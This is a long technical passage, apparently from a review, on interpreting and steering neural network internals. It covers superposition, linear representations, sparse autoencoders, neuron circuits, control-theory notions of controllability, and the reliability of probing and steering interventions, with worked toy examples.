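| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| First and second | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one factor is present, a rule that replaces negative numbers with zero recovers all three strengths exactly. When two are present, the rule gives half the true strength of each, and when all three are present, the activation is the same as when none are. The scheme therefore works only if the factors are sparse, that is, usually absent. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more appear together in only about 0.03% of inputs.

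The two neurons are the two coordinates of h. The second neuron's value is (√3/2)(a2 − a3), so it rises with the second factor and falls with the third, even if those factors are unrelated.

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five factors of unequal importance into two numbers. When the factors were usually present, the network represented the two most important along perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the two factors in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

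Larger layers have room for far more directions that barely overlap. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√4096 = 1/64. If 100 other factors are present at strength 1, together they typically shift a reading by about 10/64 ≈ 0.16, compared with a signal of 1.

These experiments show that superposition can happen in small networks with artificial data, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition, because they can occur without it. For example, if two neurons represent two factors along the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), each neuron responds to both factors, but there is no superposition because there are only as many factors as neurons.

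### Reading directions and writing directions

The direction w2 responds most strongly to the second factor, but no single neuron isolates that factor. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks generally represent factors as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, often only to justify a linear method.

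Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form, that every factor a network uses has a direction, from a weak form, that some do. One counterexample refutes the strong form. The weak form is very hard to refute, but finding a direction for one factor or in one model gives little reason to expect the same for the next. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, for example, researchers found linear representations of relations whose members often appear together in text, such as country and capital, but none for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to name the model, the layer, the factor and the dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations count as the same.

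The important distinction for control is between reading a factor from a network's representations and writing to it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines a form of the hypothesis for each and proves how the two relate. Under the reading form, a linear probe can measure the factor, while under the writing form, adding a vector changes the factor without changing any other that can vary independently of it.

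Write h for the residual stream just before the unembedding, and u(y) for the unembedding vector of token y. The model gives y a probability proportional to exp(h·u(y)), so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h·(u(queen) − u(king)).

Suppose that u(queen) − u(king), u(woman) − u(man) and all similar differences point the same way. Their shared direction r then reads gender for every such pair. Adding cv to h changes the log-odds for a pair by c times the dot product of v with that pair's difference. To write gender without affecting whether the next word is English or French, v must therefore satisfy

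v·r_gender > 0 and v·r_language = 0.

In two dimensions, let the reading directions be r_gender = (1, 0) and r_language = (1, 1). Adding r_gender to a representation raises both the gender reading and the language reading by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the gender reading by 1 and changes the language reading by 1 − 1 = 0, so (1, −1) is the writing direction for gender. The best direction for reading a factor generally differs from the direction that changes it selectively.

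The two kinds of direction coincide after a suitable change of geometry. Park and colleagues replace the ordinary dot product with

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ M b, where M = Cov(u)⁻¹,

the inverse of the covariance of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. They assume that a random word's value on one factor gives little information about its value on another, such as whether a French word refers to a woman. Under this and some technical conditions, factors that can vary freely of each other are perpendicular in the new geometry, and M turns each reading direction into the matching writing direction.

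To check this on the example, suppose every token's vector is s(1, 0) + t(1, 1), where s and t are independent and have variance 1. The covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse M has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying M by (1, 0) gives (1, −1), the writing direction found above. Multiplying M by (1, 1) gives (0, 1), which changes language but not gender.

In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, Park and colleagues found linear representations of gender, plurality and translation, among other factors, but not of the relation between a part and its whole. Lee and colleagues object that the proofs cover only the last layer, while most interventions act on earlier ones. They also consider perpendicular factors weak evidence for the theory, because random vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions too, and multiplying by an inverse covariance can make them more so.

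### Factors on curves

Models represent some factors along a curve rather than a straight line. Days of the week and months of the year lie on circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and the numbers in two-digit sums lie on spirals in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. In 2025 Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a series of interpretability articles, also reported geometric structure in a counting task.

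When the days of the week are represented as points on a circle, adding a fixed vector cannot advance every day by one. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and each later day another 51.4 degrees counterclockwise, the step from Monday to Tuesday is the vector (−0.38, 0.78). Adding this vector to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives about (−1.28, 1.22), which is well outside the circle and at an angle between Wednesday and Thursday. The result has therefore moved backwards from Thursday instead of forwards to Friday. A rotation of 51.4 degrees counterclockwise advances every day by one.

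Factors represented as circles contradict the idea that each factor has one direction, but a plane can still serve as the unit, and a dot product can read each of its two coordinates. The Transformer Circuits Thread argued in 2024 that most interpretability work could adapt to factors with several dimensions. Representations that did not combine by addition or grow stronger by scaling would be a much bigger problem. A result on GRUs, an older kind of recurrent network, comes closer to this problem, because they encode a token's position in the size of a vector instead of its direction.

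Researchers may also fail to find a direction because they chose the wrong factor, as with the discs in Othello-GPT. Linear probes scored 62–75% when classifying the discs by colour, but 99% when classifying them as "mine" or "yours".

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Probes and word pairs can only find factors that someone has thought of. A sparse autoencoder is a model trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary, without labels. For an activation h it computes

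f = max(0, W_enc(h − b) + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec f + b,

and in the basic version training minimises the average of

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ f_i.

Column i of W_dec is a direction of length 1, and f_i is how much of that direction to add. The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, the second penalises large or numerous entries in f, and λ sets the balance between them. Another common version drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries.

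The penalty can undo superposition. In the two-neuron example, an input with only the second factor has the activation w2 = (−½, 0.87). A dictionary that contains w2 needs one entry to represent it, for a penalty of 1. A dictionary of the positive and negative neuron directions needs two, for a penalty of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37. If the factors are sparse, the dictionary that lists them has the lower penalty.

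The method found a feature for words beginning with "w" in Pythia-70M. In Claude 3 Sonnet it found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, security vulnerabilities in code, and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

A description with a low sparsity penalty can still divide concepts badly. Suppose "animal" contributes (1, 0) to the activation and "dog" contributes (0, 1), so a text about a dog gives (1, 1). Separate entries for the two incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single entry along (1, 1)/√2 reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41. Training therefore favours a combined "dog" entry, and the entry that appears to represent "animal" is zero whenever the animal is a dog, which researchers call absorption. Removing the "animal" entry would then leave the representation of dogs unchanged.

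### Random networks and random seeds

Developers usually judge an autoencoder by how well it reconstructs its input and how well a language model can describe its features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested these measures in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by replacing learned weights with random ones, much as Adebayo and colleagues had done to test saliency maps.

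Researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a Llama model wrote a description from examples, then used it to judge whether marked tokens in new examples activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for these judgments were similar for trained and random networks, especially for larger models. The reconstruction measures were also similar. In a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, the descriptions did little better than chance.

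A random network still preserves some of the structure of its input. If every occurrence of "dog" starts from the same vector, an autoencoder can find a feature for "dog" after many random layers, and the description "the word dog" will be accurate. Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained networks from random ones by the variety of tokens on which a feature is active. In trained networks this variety grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, while in random networks features stayed active on only one or a few tokens. Their result implies that a good description score is poor evidence that training produced a feature, not that features from trained networks are meaningless.

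The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting point. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, but with different seeds, shared only about 30% of their features.

This can happen when the dictionary is too small. An autoencoder with two entries and no constants can represent any two of the three equally common factors at 120 degrees. All three choices give the same loss, so which factor is missing depends on the seed. More generally, no method can identify the true factors from unlabelled data without further assumptions. A feature that recurs across seeds is therefore a better candidate for something in the network than one that appears in only one dictionary.

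### The return to neurons in 2026

Neurons are part of the network itself, so using them as units doesn't depend on an autoencoder's seed or introduce reconstruction error. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether neurons can also give compact accounts of behaviour. Their main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts such as "The athlete that the managers", which should continue with "like", not "likes".

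A circuit here is a small set of units that accounts for a behaviour. The researchers ranked units by an attribution score, kept the top ones and set all others to their average values. With m for the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one,

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(none)] / [m(model) − m(none)],

where m(none) is the result with every unit at its average. If the full model scores 4, the ablated model 0 and the circuit 3.6, the faithfulness is 0.9. A second test ablates the circuit itself, which should destroy the behaviour.

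About 200 of the more than 450,000 MLP neurons per token were enough to score close to perfect on both tests. Neuron circuits were as small as those built from autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output, whose coordinates are not special, instead of the neurons inside the MLP. Switching to the neurons made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better attribution method closed the remaining gap with learned features.

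Arora and colleagues also asked the instruction-tuned version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons, picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted those into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering the group labelled "state" did not change the top answer, so a plausible label did not guarantee the expected effect. Across 50 such questions, rescaling a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

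Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) reports preliminary audits of neurons in Qwen3-32B. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. The audits suggest that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job.

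Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to growth during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Cammarata also rejects superposition as the explanation for the classic examples in image models. But the 90% figure doesn't settle that question, because a pole can respond to a single factor even when there is superposition. In the example with three factors and two neurons, both neurons are polysemantic, but three of the four poles each respond to only one factor: the positive side of the first neuron and both sides of the second.

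Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both of these seemingly unrelated cases, the neuron adds "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, though most of these represented related concepts.

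### Disputes over the new evidence

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons matter at once. They used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's loss, or prediction error, by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

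inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each had a one-line description, nobody could read that many for every token. Circuits for a particular behaviour can be much smaller, as Arora's are, although Arora and colleagues still find them too large for a person to interpret easily.

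The choice of text matters too, because a description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not fit it in new situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one purpose of interpretability is to explain unexpected behaviour in those situations.

The best evidence from human subjects favours learned dictionaries. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 481 people in total. Participants saw images that strongly activated a unit and had to recognise the common pattern in new images. They did this more reliably for dictionary units than for neurons, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers.

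This conflicts less with the language-model results than it seems to. Colin and colleagues tested ResNet50 and VGG16, image classifiers from the mid-2010s, and Cammarata reports that the deep layers of an image model from that period were hard to read until its architecture was improved. Colin's experiments also measured whether people could see a pattern, while Arora's measured whether a unit affects the output. A dictionary can make patterns easier to see without being better at isolating what affects the output.

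### What each unit implies for selective change

Suppose an operator wants to strengthen the second of the three factors at 120 degrees. Two obvious pushes change the readings as follows:

| Push | First factor | Second factor | Third factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add w2 | −0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Raise the second neuron by 1 | 0 | +0.87 | −0.87 |

Adding the direction changes the readings of both other factors. Raising the neuron leaves the first factor's reading unchanged but nearly cancels the third's if that factor is present at strength 1. No nonzero change in the plane can leave both readings unchanged, because it would have to be perpendicular to both w1 and w3. When the other two factors are absent, their readings only drop below zero, and a later layer that discards negative numbers hides the change. A test of selectivity therefore needs inputs on which the other factors are present.

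In a stream of 4,096 numbers, a push can be exactly perpendicular to as many as 4,095 independent reading directions and still change the target, as long as the target's reading direction is not a linear combination of the others. But the operator has to know which factors to protect, and a superposed network may have more of them than dimensions. If a factor's values lie on a circle, no fixed vector works for every starting value, so the operator would replace the activation's component in the plane of the circle with the point for the desired value.

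Neurons have the advantage of responding to context. Shone and Dunlap describe each neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on, so ablating one mainly affects inputs that activate it, while adding a constant direction affects every input. But even a neuron with one clear output can serve several purposes. Switching off the "John" neuron to weaken a model's knowledge of password cracking could also make it worse at naming the author of the Gospel.

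With a learned feature, the operator can avoid the reconstruction error by leaving the original activation in place and adding only the change,

h ← h + (f_new − f_old)d,

where d is the feature's direction. This does not make d selective. In the toy network with activation (c, c, 0), an autoencoder would learn the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, because h1 and h2 always vary together. Pushing along it changes y through h2, and it changes h1 as well. That is harmless only because nothing in the toy network reads h1.

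## What makes an internal factor controllable

Rudolf Kalman and other control engineers worked out exact definitions of reading and moving an internal state in the early 1960s. They describe a machine by a list of n numbers x, called its state, which changes from one time step to the next:

x′ = Ax + Bu, y = Cx.

Here x′ is the next state, u is the input an operator chooses, y is the measured output, and A, B and C are fixed matrices. The system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other. It is observable if a record of its inputs and outputs is enough to work out its state.

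Both properties have a simple test. Starting from x = 0, the inputs u₀, …, u₍ₙ₋₁₎ lead after n steps to the state

Bu₍ₙ₋₁₎ + ABu₍ₙ₋₂₎ + … + Aⁿ⁻¹Bu₀.

The operator can therefore reach only combinations of the columns of [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B], and steps after the nth add no new directions. The system is controllable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning it has n linearly independent columns. With no input, the successive outputs are Cx, CAx and so on, so the system is observable exactly when the matrix with rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n.

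A system with two states can fail both tests. Let A = diag(0.5, 0.8), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1), so that

x1′ = 0.5·x1 + u, x2′ = 0.8·x2, y = x2.

The columns B = (1, 0) and AB = (0.5, 0) have rank 1, and so do the rows C = (0, 1) and CA = (0, 0.8). The operator can set x1 to any value, but x1 never affects the output y. The output equals x2, which shrinks by a fifth at every step whatever the operator does.

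The Kalman decomposition, described in lecture slides from Stanford University, splits any linear system into four parts according to whether each is controllable and whether it is observable. Friedland, in *Controllability and Observability*, works through a system with one state of each kind, where only the controllable and observable state contributes to the relation between input and output. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that experiments on inputs and outputs can determine only the controllable and observable part of a linear system. The example above has no such part, since y is the same for every choice of u.

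A researcher can read and overwrite every entry of a neural network's activation, so the state is observable and controllable. The researcher must still find out how the activation relates to a factor. In the toy network, h1 predicts c but has no effect on y, while h3 affects y but does not predict c.

### Controlling the behaviour of a robot

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) adapts the two notions to models that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. In the paper, features are measurable properties of the robot's behaviour, such as how high it lifts an object.

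- A feature is observable at a layer if one map f gives its value from the activation for every input.
- A feature is controllable to a target set at a layer if one map g, applied to the activation, brings the feature into that set for every input.

Observability requires one map that works for all inputs. Otherwise it would be trivial, because a constant gives the right answer for any single input. Requiring one map is restrictive only if the map's form is limited. If g can be any function, and every input produces a different activation, then g can act as a lookup table with a separate edit for each input. Buurmeijer and colleagues restrict f to linear maps and g to additions.

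Their controller makes the smallest push that brings a linear reading into a target range. Let the reading be r = w·h + b and the range run from r_min to r_max. If r is already inside, the controller does nothing. If r is too low, the push v must satisfy w·v ≥ r_min − r. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

|v| ≥ (r_min − r) / |w|,

and the shortest push that achieves this points along w:

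v = (r_min − r) w / |w|².

If r is too high, r_max replaces r_min. For example, let w = (3, 4), b = 0 and h = (1, 0), with a target range from 8 to 10. The reading is 3, so the controller adds (5/25)(3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8). The new activation is (1.6, 0.8), and its reading is 4.8 + 3.2 = 8. The reading uses the average activation over all tokens, so the controller adds v to every token's activation. This is the smallest overall change that moves the average by v.

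This guarantees the new reading but not the robot's behaviour. Suppose the target reading is 1 on the toy network with c = 0. A controller built on the probe (1, 0, 0) adds (1, 0, 0), and y stays at 0. A controller built on the equally accurate probe (½, ½, 0) adds (1, 1, 0), and y rises to 3.

Buurmeijer and colleagues therefore also tested behaviour, using the robot model π0.5 in a simulator and on a real robot arm. They compared their controller with the unmodified model, with prompting, and with "value vectors", an earlier method that overwrites activations. The simulated task had 100 runs per method and each hardware task had 50.

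| Desired behaviour | Unmodified | Prompting | Value vectors | Smallest push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base (simulator) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle (hardware) | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender (hardware) | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven (hardware) | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

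In another simulated task, the robot had to lift an object by at most 0.10 m or at least 0.20 m while carrying it. With the controller, the robot met each limit much more often and still completed most of its tasks. With value vectors, it met the upper limit in about 74% of runs and the lower limit in none. When it sampled up to 100 candidate actions and kept the best, it met either limit in fewer than 10% of runs. This sampling increased computing time by 583%, compared with about 1% for the controller.

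These are strong results for a method that needs one linear probe, which the team fitted for the hardware tasks on just 50 runs of the unmodified model. But they don't meet the definition's requirement of "every input". The method fails about a quarter of the time on the two grasping tasks, and even 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%.

### Target, rule and dial

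The definition also allows some interventions that nobody would call control. For example, a robot that never moves keeps its lift below 0.10 m on every run. Controllability in a fuller sense needs further conditions, and a case that fails only one of them shows most clearly what that condition adds.

A hypothetical network draws a fence post from two hidden numbers, h1 for its height and h2 for its width. Ordinary inputs produce every combination of values from 1 to 10. Replacing h1 with any value t in that range controls the height perfectly.

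**The intervention reaches the target.** If the operator wants a height of 12 but keeps h1 within its usual range, the post grows only to 10, even though the intervention is otherwise fine.

**One rule works across inputs.** Suppose the network stores a post's height as h1 for photographs and as −h1 for sketches, and the operator may only add a fixed number to h1. For any single picture, some number makes the post taller by 2. But adding 2 to h1 for every picture makes the photographed posts taller and the sketched ones shorter.

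**A controllable factor produces a graded response.** A rule that copies h1 from a stored picture of a post of height 10 produces a good post of height 10 from any input, but it has no setting that produces one of height 7.

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) measured similar properties in language models and image generators. They controlled the models by prompting, so their numbers do not describe internal edits, but they show how a model can have one of these properties without another. They call a model controllable if the operator can reach the target from every starting conversation, using a different prompt for each if necessary. They separately measure calibration, which is how closely the output follows the request.

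With five examples in the prompt and five turns of dialogue, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could produce every level of formality on a 0-to-1 scale from at least 90% of the starting conversations. Qwen followed the requested level more closely, with a median error of 0.09. SmolLM3-3B could not cover the scale. When Cheng and colleagues asked the image generator FLUX-s for between 0 and 20 objects, the number it drew rose with the number requested, with a median correlation above 0.9, but was typically off by about 3.5.

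Their method can also support the claim that a target is out of reach. Divide the possible outcomes into N bins and suppose that a random request hits each reachable bin with probability at least p. The chance that m runs miss a particular reachable bin is at most (1 − p)^m, so the chance that they miss any of them is at most N(1 − p)^m. With 10 bins and p = 0.05, 104 runs bring this bound below 5%. The runs can still miss an outcome that random requests produce with probability less than p.

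### Selectivity and competence

**Other factors stay the same.** Suppose a network draws trees, which grow thicker trunks as they get taller. An intervention that increases height and thickness together produces the same picture as natural growth, but an operator who wanted only a taller tree has also changed the trunk.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, score an intervention on how fully it changes the target (completeness) and how little it changes anything else (selectivity). This selectivity is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name, which compares a probe's accuracy on real and random labels. For both scores they train separate "validation" probes, which play no part in the intervention. The distance between two sets of probabilities P and Q is half the sum of the absolute differences, written TV(P, Q). Then

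completeness = 1 − TV(target after, goal),

selectivity = 1 − TV(other factor after, other factor before) / m,

where m is the largest shift possible from the starting probabilities. If the goal is "plural" and the probe gives plural a probability of 0.9 after the edit, the completeness is 0.9. If the probability for another noun being plural falls from 0.7 to 0.35, that is half the largest possible shift of 0.7, so the selectivity is 0.5. The harmonic mean of the two scores, which the team calls reliability, is 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.4 ≈ 0.64. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but the harmonic mean gives it little credit.

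The experiment tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". The target was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", which determines whether the verb is "locks" or "lock". The factor to protect was the grammatical number of the nearer noun, "keys". The table gives results for BERT's final layer, with each method at the strength where it was most reliable.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
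|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves the activation across the boundaries of linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Follows the gradient of a non-linear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Repeatedly deletes the directions that linear probes use | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletes a small subspace that linear probes use | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Stronger settings raised completeness and eventually lowered selectivity for every method. Gradient methods such as FGSM were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

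The two deletion methods' low completeness may be due more to their goal than to the methods themselves. Canby and colleagues point out that no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the validation probes were never trained on an activation like the one deletion aims to produce. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same scores on larger models and reports perfect completeness for a new method on grammar tests that include Llama 3 8B, though FGSM was more selective on one of the tests.

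Both scores measure only what probes read, so the network's output must be tested too. On the toy network, a validation probe that reads h1 would give the useless push (1, 0, 0) a completeness of 1. Canby and colleagues also ran the rest of BERT to see how its output changed. BERT had chosen the right verb form in 98.6% of the sentences before the intervention, but at most settings AlterRep made it choose the wrong one almost every time.

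**The output stays competent.** If the network saw few posts of height 10 in training, it may draw them with broken edges, even from ordinary inputs. Setting h1 to 10 then produces the same flawed picture, with the right height and width but broken edges. Scores for target and protected factors do not detect this flaw, so Buurmeijer and colleagues counted completed tasks separately.

### Staying in the natural range

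**The network stays in states it normally visits.** If the fence-post network had a third number, a copy of the height that the drawing ignores, replacing h1 alone would create a mismatch that no ordinary input produces, but the picture would still be correct.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions often move activations outside their natural range. Even swapping one coordinate between two ordinary activations can have this effect. If a class fills a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0), then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They also measured this effect in real models after shifting activations along an average difference, after reconstructing them with a sparse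 autoencoder, and after swaps of the kind used in distributed alignment search.

Leaving the range is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore the change, as they ignore the copied height. It is more serious if the change activates neurons that natural inputs leave silent. Grant and colleagues give an example with an activation of four numbers and three neurons:

n1 = max(0, 0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)

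n2 = max(0, h2 − 0.5)

n3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The network outputs "A" if the neurons' activations sum to a positive number. Subtracting the average activation for class B from the average for class A gives the steering vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Input | Activation | n1 | n2 | n3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
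| Class B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B after push | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B after push | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The push changes both class-B answers to "A". In one case it works through n1, as a natural class-A input can. In the other it works entirely through n3, which is inactive on every natural input, so we can learn nothing from this case about how the network normally recognises class A.

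The same push can have a side effect that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, "C", to the network, which becomes more likely as a separate context value rises. With their weights, unedited inputs give "C" only when this value exceeds 1.25. After the push that activates n3, the threshold falls to 0.75. An operator who tests the push only at context values below 0.75 would miss the side effect.

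An operator can't avoid the problem by using only steered activations that a real prompt could also produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under mild assumptions about the model and its training, a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that a prompt can produce. Prompts can be listed one by one, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and a shift has probability zero of landing exactly on one. A vector chosen to force a match at one token fails to match at the next.

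The theorem concerns exact equality, so it rules out good and bad interventions alike. A usable condition must instead be based on how far an activation is from natural ones, or on whether normally silent neurons become active. Mishra and colleagues conclude that steering a model into misbehaving does not show that a user could get the same behaviour with a prompt, which matters for safety testing.

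### Matching a natural change

**The result matches what a natural change of the factor would produce.** Suppose the operator makes an oak taller without thickening its trunk. The change is selective, and the state is in the usual range if the training pictures include tall, thin trees of other species. But if the oak had grown naturally, its trunk would have thickened too. Selectivity and natural change can therefore conflict unless the operator decides whether the consequences of a factor count as side effects.

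Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, specify which quantities an edit should change and which should stay the same. They trained a recurrent network with a hidden state of 192 numbers to predict how two discs move and collide in a box. They then edited the hidden state once to try to change one component of a disc's velocity, and the network predicted the next 12 steps by itself. A simulator supplied the correct future for the changed velocity. The edit was supposed to change later positions and collisions, and only quantities that the new velocity would not affect had to stay the same.

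The edit used four directions, found from differences between hidden states with and without the velocity change. A separate linear rule with a constant term used the original physical state and the requested change to predict how much of each direction to add, so the method did not require the target hidden state. Velocity edits passed the team's tests, including comparisons with random edits and edits for the wrong target. The procedure also met the team's replication standard of success on two of three newly trained networks. Position edits failed the specificity tests.

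This test is demanding because the edit has to produce a whole series of correct consequences, but the setting was favourable because the networks had seen examples of changed velocities in training. Liu and Chen limit their claim to the edit sizes and times they tested, and do not claim that the four directions are four physical variables. The effect of the edit also spread quickly to the rest of the hidden state.

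### Operating a network and explaining it

The conditions needed to control a network differ from those needed to claim that a unit carries a factor when the network runs normally.

| Condition | To operate the network | To claim that a unit carries the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the target | Needed | A clear effect in the right direction is enough |
| One rule across inputs | Needed for the inputs in use | Needed for the inputs the claim covers |
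| Graded response | Only if intermediate values matter | Only if the claim is about amounts |
| Selective | Needed for factors the user cares about | Needed, or the unit may carry something else |
| Competent output | Needed | Not needed |
| Natural range | Useful protection against hidden side effects | Needed, at least for the neurons that produce the effect |
| Matches a natural change | Only if the consequences must be right | Needed |

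Useful engineering and good evidence about a model's internals can come from different interventions. As a baseline in the robot experiments, Buurmeijer and colleagues clipped the robot's movement commands directly, which worked well at keeping the lift within its limits but involved no internal representation. An ablation that ruins a model's grammar can be good evidence about what information a unit carries, even though it would be unsuitable for deployment.

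### Why a working push does not identify a representation

In the toy network, several vectors raise y by exactly 3 when c is 0. The last column gives the reading of the probe (½, ½, 0) on the new state. This probe reads 1 when c is naturally 1.

| Added vector | New state | y | Probe reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | ½ |
| (5, 1, 0) | (5, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 0 |
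| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 1 |

Any vector whose second and third entries add up to 1 has the same effect, whatever its first entry. If we also require a natural state, only (1, 1, 0) remains, but this vector includes h1, which has no effect on y. A push can therefore meet all seven conditions even if part of it is unnecessary. Identifying the unnecessary part takes a further experiment, such as removing h1 from the push and finding that y still rises to 3.

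Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the same is true of language models. Let o(h) be the vocabulary scores that follow from an activation h, and let J be the matrix of their derivatives with respect to h. For a small push,

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv.

The null space of J contains every vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Adding such a vector changes nothing, because

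J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv.

If the null space contains a nonzero vector, infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect, to this approximation. For the toy network, J is (0, 3, 3), and its null space consists of all linear combinations of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, −1).

The algebra is correct but harder to apply to a language model. The vocabulary has more entries than the activation has dimensions, so J could have full rank, in which case its null space contains only zero. J also depends on the prompt, so v₀ is harmless everywhere only if it lies in the null space for every prompt. Suppose the toy network used y = 3·h2 + 3·h3 for some prompts and y = 3·h1 for others. Adding either (0, 1, 0) or (5, 1, 0) would raise y by 3 on the first set of prompts, but on the second set they would raise it by 0 and 15 respectively.

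To estimate the size of the null space, Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the directions in which activations vary noticeably over 200 prompts. They found about 60 of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B and between 116 and 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B, and took the rest to be inert. But the output may still depend on directions in which activations rarely vary. In the toy network, h3 never varies, yet y depends on it as strongly as on h2. The null-space fractions they report also do not follow from their formula. For example, 57 active directions out of 4,096 leave 98.6%, not 94.3%.

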